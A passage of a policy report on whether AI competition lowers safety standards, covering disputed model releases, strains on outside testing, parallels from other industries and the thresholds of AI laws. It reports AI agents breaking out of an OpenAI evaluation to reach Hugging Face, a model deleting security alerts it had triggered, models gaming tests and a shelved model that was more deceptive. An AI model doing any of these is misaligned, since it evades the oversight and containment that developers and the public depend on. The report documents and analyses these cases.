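Nine companies are too few to separate these causes, especially since the causes overlap. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu all trail the leading developers, are based outside the United States and publish open weights. xAI is the most informative exception. It is American, has plenty of chips and has built some of the largest models, advantages that might explain the leaders' better scores, yet the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. This suggests that the priorities of the people in charge matter, as does the case of Mistral,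 whose leaders play down extreme risks. However, commercial interest could also explain both companies' behaviour.

Priorities can also change quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of the model's successor for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu said the new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the delay was needed. The Chinese company still had far less computing power than its American rivals and still intended to publish the weights. The main difference was that its new model's abilities worried it, although the criticism of GLM-5.2 in July may also have played a part.

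## Are models being released with too little testing?

Nobody has settled how much testing a frontier model needs, so the simplest way to judge a release is to compare it with what the developer promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for releases that seem to break companies' own safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes three such releases: xAI's in August 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's in February 2026. xAI clearly broke its rule. Whether OpenAI and Google broke theirs depends on how one reads the rule or on facts that only the company knows.

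### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "high" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed all three of the company's tests for it. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed 8.

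OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of any model that reaches its threshold for high cyber ability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives the company or sabotages its work while its staff are using it. The list of requirements makes no exception for models that can't work independently for long. But a neighbouring column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

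OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use fell short of what a full safeguards report would need, because the monitoring didn't work in real time and so couldn't prevent harm. It argued that it didn't have to meet that standard, calling the wording of its own requirement "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had. It also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

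The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which California's Senate Bill 53 makes legally binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

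The wording favours the critics, though not decisively. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which predates the dispute, gives the same reading of the rule as the critics but qualifies it with "probably". Under the framework, OpenAI can also cite a model's lack of autonomous ability as evidence that it has dealt with misalignment. So OpenAI could have accepted that the rule applied and tried to satisfy it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone for long, though this would have been hard to show without a robust test.

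The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, found persistent weaknesses in long-term planning, and the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. But CAISI saw it make progress on hacking tasks over tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's own simulated attacks, the model found a leaked key, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and tried similar things after OpenAI fixed the leak.

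### Deep Think and the tests of an earlier model

A week later, Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher quotes Google's promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had come out three months earlier, but the Midas Project found no new risk evaluation for the upgrade.

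When the group asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported its safety information separately in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the upgrade. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

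Press reports don't settle the matter. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) calls the upgraded Deep Think the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supports the Midas Project's suspicion. IT Brief UK describes Deep Think as a mode within the Gemini 3 family, but this doesn't rule out the suspicion, because Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to that family too.

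No one disputes the dates or the scores. Part of the jump in scores might come from letting the same model reason for longer, so it doesn't prove that the underlying model was new. But Google's promise depends on how much performance improves, whatever the cause. If the spokesperson's second answer is accurate, Google did test the upgrade and its failure was in disclosure, but the public couldn't tell whether the upgrade had been tested.

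### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework under which it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a model the company was releasing.

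xAI gave reasons for going ahead. It had built the model for programming and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern in the result. It also thought the overall risk was low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. However, the framework had no exception for programming models, and the model card itself notes that people could use this one for general chat. xAI didn't mention in the card that the result was over its limit.

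AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and The Information reported it soon after. xAI had broken only its own policy, because California's law took effect four months later.

It is much less clear that the release was dangerous. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Answering yes counts as a lie if the model answers no when asked neutrally. AI Lab Watch considers this a poor test of misalignment, because a model may detect that it is being tested, and because being willing to lie on instruction has little to do with pursuing goals of its own. It also thinks a 50% limit is far too lax. The breach is therefore better evidence of how seriously xAI took its rule than of how dangerous the model was.

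Later models scored just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast, or 63% with reasoning off, and Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI (2025) kept the rule in its December framework. By June 2026, xAI (2026) had replaced it with a general promise to release models only if it judges the risks acceptable. Outsiders would find it very hard to show that xAI had broken that promise.

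### Late and missing safety reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card only in August. AI Lab Watch reports that the model had no meaningful safeguards at first. It would still explain how to make the nerve gas sarin even after xAI had published the card and claimed to have added protections. A card that comes out on time can also be wrong. Five days after publishing xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected its results on four tests, including MASK and one on self-harm.

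Watchdogs can catch a company this way only if it publishes both a rule and a result. They could catch xAI's breach because the company published the 71.9% figure. They can't make the same comparison for developers with no framework, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, or for small developers that publish no safety evaluations. The documented cases therefore come from companies that disclose a fair amount, and they probably miss the least-tested models. There is little systematic evidence on how often small developers fail to publish safety evaluations. The Midas Project also looks specifically for violations, so its cases can't show what share of releases follow the rules.

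### Why testing falls behind

Outside testers say they have less and less time to study AI models before release. In July 2026, some told Axios that they sometimes had days, where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several groups may also have to share one usage-capped connection to the model, so they can't run large tests before the deadline. These accounts come from unnamed testers, and Axios gives no figures for how common the problem is.

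Tests are also becoming more expensive. Models now do so well on many cybersecurity benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At that price, buying 40 flaws for a benchmark would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

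The amount of testing needed grows with the number of models, because a result for one model says only so much about another. It also grows with the number of major updates. OpenAI's hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking just one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Suppose 20 specialists could each do 1,700 hours of such work a year, or 34,000 hours in total. Their time per test would shrink as follows:

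| New models a year | Hours per model | Hours per test if each model also has two major updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,400 | 1,133 |
| 30 | 1,133 | 378 |
| 100 | 340 | 113 |

New developers can hire their own testers, but they all turn to the same few outside groups. CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, Irregular and Apollo Research all examined GPT-5.3-Codex. Hiring more testers helps less than the table suggests, because results depend so much on skill. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, or about one every 230 hours. The AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours, though that jailbreak needed up to 200 attempts per request and worked on 78% of the requests. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled teams succeeded faster, while less skilled teams spent longer and found none.

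Computing power also limits testing. Tests must run longer as models become able to work for longer. CAISI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after 50 million tokens. Developers need the same chips to train their next model and serve customers, so every long test has a commercial cost.

Automation can make up for some of this. OpenAI's framework cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with slower expert studies when its safety advisers ask for them. Developers also reuse earlier test results. Hired testers attacked the filter for GPT-5.3-Codex while it was running with older models, and OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. Reusing results saves a lot of time when two models are similar, but if they differ, the developer may find out only after release. This is why it matters which model Deep Think was running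 on.

Outside testers are in a weak position to ask for more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested, so even a long deadline doesn't guarantee reliable results.

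### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's testing itself did harm in July 2026, when agents taking part in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

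*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards in such tests, since refusals would hide what a model can do. But the test environment then has to contain the model. Anthropic had a similar failure when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests run without its usual monitoring.

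Neither company was short of money or expertise, and more hours of the same testing would have given the agents more chances to escape. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. A long evaluation just before release would come too late to prevent that.

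The incident also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put in place its misalignment safeguards for internal use. The break-in shows that the danger behind the disputed rule was real, though not that OpenAI had broken its framework in February. By August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't quickly rule out a serious breach.

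### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI then accepted delays that it could have avoided. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its test environments. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In September, it disclosed another escape and paused training again.

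Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

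This is the strongest evidence against the view that companies always release on schedule whatever their tests find. OpenAI gave up a planned release even though it had close rivals. But it did so two months after a very public failure, when another incident would have been especially damaging. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came out by mid-November. The episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay, or whether a company without a recent scandal would have held the model back.

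### Which cases can be traced to competition?

Showing that competition shortened a model's testing would require evidence such as a planned test that the company dropped after a rival's announcement, or an employee's account of such a decision. No such evidence has emerged for any of the three releases.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest example of competition weakening safety precautions. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes a closely watched race in AI programming that OpenAI believed it was now leading. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* notes that the model came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI could have lost its lead by waiting for better internal monitoring, which gave it a motive not to wait. But badly drafted rules and monitoring that wasn't ready would explain the same facts.

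The only evidence that competition rushed Deep Think's release is its timing, in a month when several companies released models. Google may have hurried, or it may have thought its existing tests were enough. Competition isn't the most likely explanation in xAI's case. AI Lab Watch attributes the company's weak precautions to a tiny safety staff and a lack of will, and a company like that might ignore its own limit even without rivals.

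Gallagher argues that the pattern matters more than any single case and blames competition for it. This is plausible and fits Holden Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic to declare models below its thresholds. But three cases chosen because they look like violations can't show how much of the pattern is due to competition.

The shorter deadlines for outside testers are easier to connect to competition between developers than the Hugging Face incident is. The deadlines affect several testers at once, and Axios reports them alongside a race among American companies to bring models to market. One company's carelessness or one badly written rule would probably not have affected so many testers. Still, a developer without rivals might also cut testing time if it could build new models faster than before. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI left the safeguards off to measure what its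 models could do, and nothing made public so far suggests that it neglected the isolation of its test environment to keep up with a competitor.

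## Does competition always lower safety standards?

AI developers release too few models and disclose too little about their testing for anyone to tell how an additional competitor affects safety standards. Older industries have better records. Economists have compared places and periods with few competitors to those with many, and found that standards fell as competition increased in some industries but not in others.

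### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. But most also sell repairs, and a driver whose car fails may go to another garage for them. A garage can keep the customer by passing a car that should fail. This is illegal, but it suits the driver, and the extra pollution mostly harms other people.

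*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. It compared pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage, controlling for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with an increase of slightly under 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, that equates to roughly one in every 100 cars that would have failed passing instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

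Cars in busy areas could be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases in which competition shouldn't matter. Some garages test only company fleets and have no other customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made no clear difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.

The car's age also mattered, because older cars are easier to cheat with. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 can pass the test with two incomplete self-checks, while newer cars are allowed only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

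New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no rivals nearby, their pass rates were almost a percentage point lower than those of established garages. But their pass rates rose four times as much with each additional rival, so they were more lenient than established garages when they had five or more rivals. About three quarters of new garages closed within two years, which gave them a strong reason to please customers.

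The closest parallel in AI would be a market in which developers choose their own outside testers and can drop a strict one. The result less clearly applies to developers themselves, because they can also compete on price and ability. The difference between older and newer cars is probably the most relevant finding for AI. Competition weakened the standard only where cheating was easy, and a developer that wants a reassuring safety result can often get one by testing less thoroughly.

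### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for its own rating and wants it to be high. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the industry until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. It rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most kinds of transport.

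*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies how Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, especially to companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating. The agencies' ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

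The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. When competition was low, companies that S&P rated risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe. When competition was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agency saves *c* a year by being less thorough, and has a probability *q* of being found out and losing future profits worth *V*. Thoroughness then pays only if *qV* > *c*. If *n* agencies share total future profits of *T* equally, the condition becomes

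*n* < *qT*/*c*.

With *T* = 1,000, *c* = 10 and *q* = 5%, being thorough is more profitable than cutting corners when there are up to four agencies, but not when there are six. If mistakes are harder to detect and *q* is 3%, it is more profitable with no more than two. This result depends on the assumption that an agency with fewer customers saves just as much by cutting corners, which is reasonable for AI because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it.

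Other economists dispute the finding about higher ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Research on other markets is mixed. HKUST (2023) describes a study of global agencies in which greater market power was associated with stricter ratings. After American regulators recognised a Japanese competitor, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere.

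The effect of competition on government debt ratings depended on which rival grew. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the only established agency that rated them.

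Rating agencies and AI developers can both go years before evidence shows that they were careless. Many companies issue bonds that last ten or twenty years, and a model that could help with a biological attack might be on the market for a long time before anybody tries to use it for one. AI developers get much faster feedback on common failures, such as bad advice or broken code. The evidence from rating agencies is therefore most relevant to precautions against rare disasters.

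### Airlines before and after deregulation

Until 1978, the American government limited price competition between airlines and controlled which of them could enter the market. When it lifted these restrictions, many people feared that airlines with lower profits would spend less on maintenance and training.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profit margins in the previous year. Airlines with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it doesn't just mean that well-run airlines are both safer and more profitable. It was clearest for small airlines and unclear for the largest.

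Later research complicates this result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets.

Rose's data also concern profits, not the number of rivals. A before-and-after comparison is more direct, and it doesn't support the fears about deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, reports that the accident rate fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. Accidents had been falling for decades and stayed close to the earlier trend, so the drop can't be credited to competition, but competition didn't visibly slow the improvement either. By Rose's earlier estimate, profit margins would have had to fall by about 80 percentage points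 to cancel out an improvement that large.

One study in the review followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines did send them to the maintenance shop less often after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. A company that does less checking may have learned which checks were unnecessary. The same could be true of an AI developer that shortens its tests, though it would need good data on failures to know.

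The evidence on new airlines is mixed. From 1979 to 1986, passengers on 19 new airlines had about a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on a flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the new airlines had only three fatal accidents, each on a different airline. Most studies of all accidents, including the much more common non-fatal ones, found that new airlines did no worse than established ones.

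Flying has kept getting safer. According to MIT News' *Study*, the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Arnold Barnett, who led the research, credits better technology, training and the work of regulators. But the death rate in the least safe group of countries is still 36.5 times that in the safest.

### Visible failures, liability and regulators

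The three industries differ in who pays, who gets hurt and how soon anyone notices a failure.

| | Emissions tests | Corporate credit ratings | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Driver | Company seeking the rating | Passenger | User or business |
| Who bears the harm | The public | Investors | Mostly passengers and crew | Users and the public |
| When a failure shows | Rarely | Often after years | At once, in a crash | From minutes to years |

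Competition seems most likely to lower standards when customers benefit from leniency and other people are harmed by it. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, among whom other researchers found that competition helped. Investors want accurate forecasts, indirectly pay the analysts, and soon learn whether a forecast was right. AI has both kinds of customer. A hospital wants a model that doesn't invent drug doses, so competition could make models more reliable for hospitals. A programmer annoyed by refusals has little reason to pay for better protection against biological weapons.

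The visibility of crashes probably isn't enough to explain why flying is safe. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't judge the safety of aviation software directly, and the economist Savage writes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Passengers do learn about crashes, but an airline's financial losses after one aren't very severe. Rose reports that an airline's share price falls by about 1.5% in the two days after a fatal accident. Once the industry was deregulated, an airline may also have lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic after a crash, though the evidence for this is weak and most of the effect was over within two months.

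Liability gives airlines only a limited incentive to improve safety, because they are usually well insured. After an at-fault accident, an airline's extra liability premiums over the next five years totaled about 90% of one year's premium. Lawsuits would also be a weak deterrent against AI disasters too costly for any developer to pay for.

There is better evidence for the effect of a strong regulator. Deregulation removed controls on airline fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still regulated safety. At about the same time, it introduced stricter training, maintenance and equipment rules for small commuter airlines. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, even though they were taking over routes from larger airlines in a more competitive market. The rate fell mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused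 fewer accidents.

Regulators have much less control over AI than over aviation. After a crash in 1979, the FAA withdrew its approval of the DC-10 and grounded all of them in the United States. No authority could do the same to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Aviation regulators can also learn from many past accidents, while AI regulators have to judge risks that may never have caused one.

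The type of competition also matters. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small companies does not necessarily lead to misconduct if companies respond to new rivals by specialising. AI developers could specialise in systems for banks or hospitals, where reliability attracts customers. The model also predicts less misconduct when a dilemma provokes an emotional response. Employees may therefore resist removing protections for children more strongly than cutting two weeks from a test programme.

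### The race to the top

Some people in the industry argue that rivalry can improve safety even without a strong regulator. The best-known version of this argument is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the company set out to start a race to the top. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that a reputation for responsible practices attracts talented staff, so rivals have to adopt the same practices to compete for those staff.

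Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real". He also sees a tension in his own strategy, because Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he calls for new laws, so he evidently doesn't expect good examples to be enough.

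Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a safety practice spreading between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example before the Seoul pledge required it, which fits Amodei's account. Most later frameworks are weaker evidence for it, because the companies that wrote them had already signed the pledge. Some signatories still had no framework by late 2025, so Anthropic's example and the pledge together were not enough to get every company to adopt one.

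There are a few other signs of a race to the top. Meta disclosed more testing in 2026 and improved its grade in the AI Safety Index. Four months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic now promises to try to match rivals' better safeguards if the cost is similar. But Meta and Zhipu may have had other reasons, such as public criticism or the abilities of their own models.

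The evidence against a strong race to the top is at least as good as the evidence for one. Meta's grade improved, but the average of the five lower-ranked companies fell. FAR.AI also found weaknesses for which other developers already had working defences, so proven safeguards don't spread to everyone. Companies may also copy exceptions, such as Anthropic's clause on careless competitors, and Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's weaker pause commitments will spread.

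Amodei has a stake in the argument, since it justifies building frontier models at a company that warns about them. His account of recruiting doesn't name any practice that spread in this way, so outsiders can't check it. The mechanism he describes is still plausible, but it probably favours what job candidates can easily see, such as a published policy or a respected research team, over less visible measures, such as an extra month of testing or better protection against spies.

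The pressure to keep researchers who care about safety is strongest between companies that compete for the same people. Google DeepMind might lose a researcher to Anthropic over safety, but a developer in China that hires mostly at home faces less of this risk. As AI development spreads to more countries, a growing share of developers may not face this pressure.

### The benefits of having many developers

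Even if having more developers lowers the average safety standard, having very few would create other dangers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) discuss both problems in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving another customer costs little.

A monopoly has some safety advantages. A company with no rivals has no reason to skip tests to release first, and if it acts responsibly, society gets more time to understand and regulate the technology. Vipra and Korinek also report that some safety researchers think a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. For example, an inspectorate with 30 experts could assign ten to each of three developers, but only one to each of 30.

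Having few AI companies to monitor doesn't guarantee good monitoring, however. Inspectors need access and the power to act, and a dominant company could use its money and political influence to deny them both. A regulator can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. Vipra and Korinek expect this risk to grow as the market becomes more concentrated.

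Less competition might not slow AI development. A few highly profitable companies could each afford larger training runs than many companies with thin profits, and could use their buying power to get chips and researchers more cheaply. They might therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Race models usually leave out this effect because they assume that the number of competitors doesn't affect the resources each one has.

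A single dominant model would also be a single point of failure. If most banks, shops and hospitals used the same one, a hidden bias or an attack on its training data could affect all of them at once. The model's owner could ruin businesses by cutting off their access. With several suppliers, customers could switch to another model, provided it didn't have the same fault. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so models from ten developers offer much less protection than ten independent ones would.

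Having several developers can also help with alignment, because nobody knows which training methods will keep very capable models under control, and different developers can try different ones. If one method fails, developers can switch to a better one, but only if the failure is mild enough to survive, the developer responsible notices and reports it, and others are already trying something different. More developers add little variety if they mostly copy the leader's methods or distil its models.

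Open-weight developers make outside scrutiny easier because researchers can examine the weights and repeat tests without the developer's permission or the usage caps that outside testers complain about. The results can also help attackers. In 2023, researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to create attacks that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Vipra and Korinek count this as a harm of open release because it undermined other companies' safeguards. But those companies also learned of a weakness that a malicious attacker might otherwise have found first.

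The strongest reason for wanting many developers may be that AI could give enormous power to whoever controls it. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated power centralisation almost exactly as severe as competitive dynamics. A policy that reduced racing by leaving one company or government in charge could replace one serious risk with another.

Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new entrants and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. Their paper dates from September 2023, before Chinese open-weight developers came close to the frontier, and a national regulator can't treat a foreign developer as a utility. But their argument is still a good reason not to judge a market's safety by its number of developers alone, because safety can also depend on whether regulators supervise developers effectively or have been captured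 by them.

### Other causes of weaker standards

Investors' desire for a return could also lead a company to lower its standards, even if it has no close rivals. Vipra and Korinek note that Microsoft and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggest that such investors might dilute the companies' commitment to safety. OpenAI limited investors' profits at the time, but the limit on Microsoft's investment was reportedly 100 times the original sum. Even the top 1% of American venture capital funds return only about 29 times what investors put in, so the limit did little to reduce the desire for growth.

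Government policy can change safety standards even when the number of developers stays the same. The commuter airlines became safer when the FAA tightened their rules, and Anthropic listed American politics turning against regulation among its reasons for rewriting its own policy. A company may drop an expensive precaution because it no longer expects the law to require it, whether or not it is worried about a rival.

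Worse relations between the United States and China could lower safety standards even if no new developers appeared. In the simplest model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity matters as much as the number of teams, so two teams with an enmity of 1 take as much risk as four teams with an enmity of 0.5.

Amodei cites this rivalry as one reason not to pause, writing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Companies can also exaggerate the rivalry, and Vipra and Korinek describe the wish to stay ahead of China as a rhetorical tool in technology companies' lobbying. When a company blames foreign competition for a weaker rule, it may be describing real pressure, seeking favours from its government, or both.

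Competition between companies is still relevant alongside these explanations. Investors and national rivalry might explain why a company is in a hurry, but not why companies' frameworks refer to other developers' models or safeguards. The causes also affect one another. For example, investors may become impatient because a competitor has just released a better model.

Even a single AI developer couldn't be sure how dangerous its model was, and it would still want to start earning money from it. But the emissions tests suggest that measurement also affects how much harm competition does, since extra rivals made garages more lenient only where cheating was easy. Better safety tests might therefore reduce the effect of competition on standards, even if the number of AI developers keeps growing.

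## Which developers do laws and pledges reach, and what could make standards hold?

The FAA's stricter rules made commuter airlines safer because every commuter airline had to follow them, but the main AI laws cover only some developers. California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to decide whom to cover, and the two states also use revenue.

### Three laws and their thresholds

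| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Yearly revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents |
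| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law has two tiers. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or started to, must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also have a framework and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The fines apply only to these large developers.

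The EU's duties start at a much lower level. Developers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission's guidelines put at roughly 10^23 FLOP and above, must document their models and summarise the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds the safety duties in the table. Developers can comply by following the July 2025 Code of Practice or by meeting the same duties in their own way. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

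The EU could fine a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation.

Several kinds of developer fall outside these laws. Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2.5 with 1.7 times as much compute to reach the EU's higher threshold and 17 times as much to reach the American one. A start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still avoid California's main duties if it had little revenue. People who modify other developers' models are mostly not covered either. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

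The EU Act covers foreign developers that offer a model in Europe, even as a free download. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep getting larger, but better training methods also let developers reach any given level of ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 becomes cheaper as follows:

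| Year | Compute needed for the same ability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
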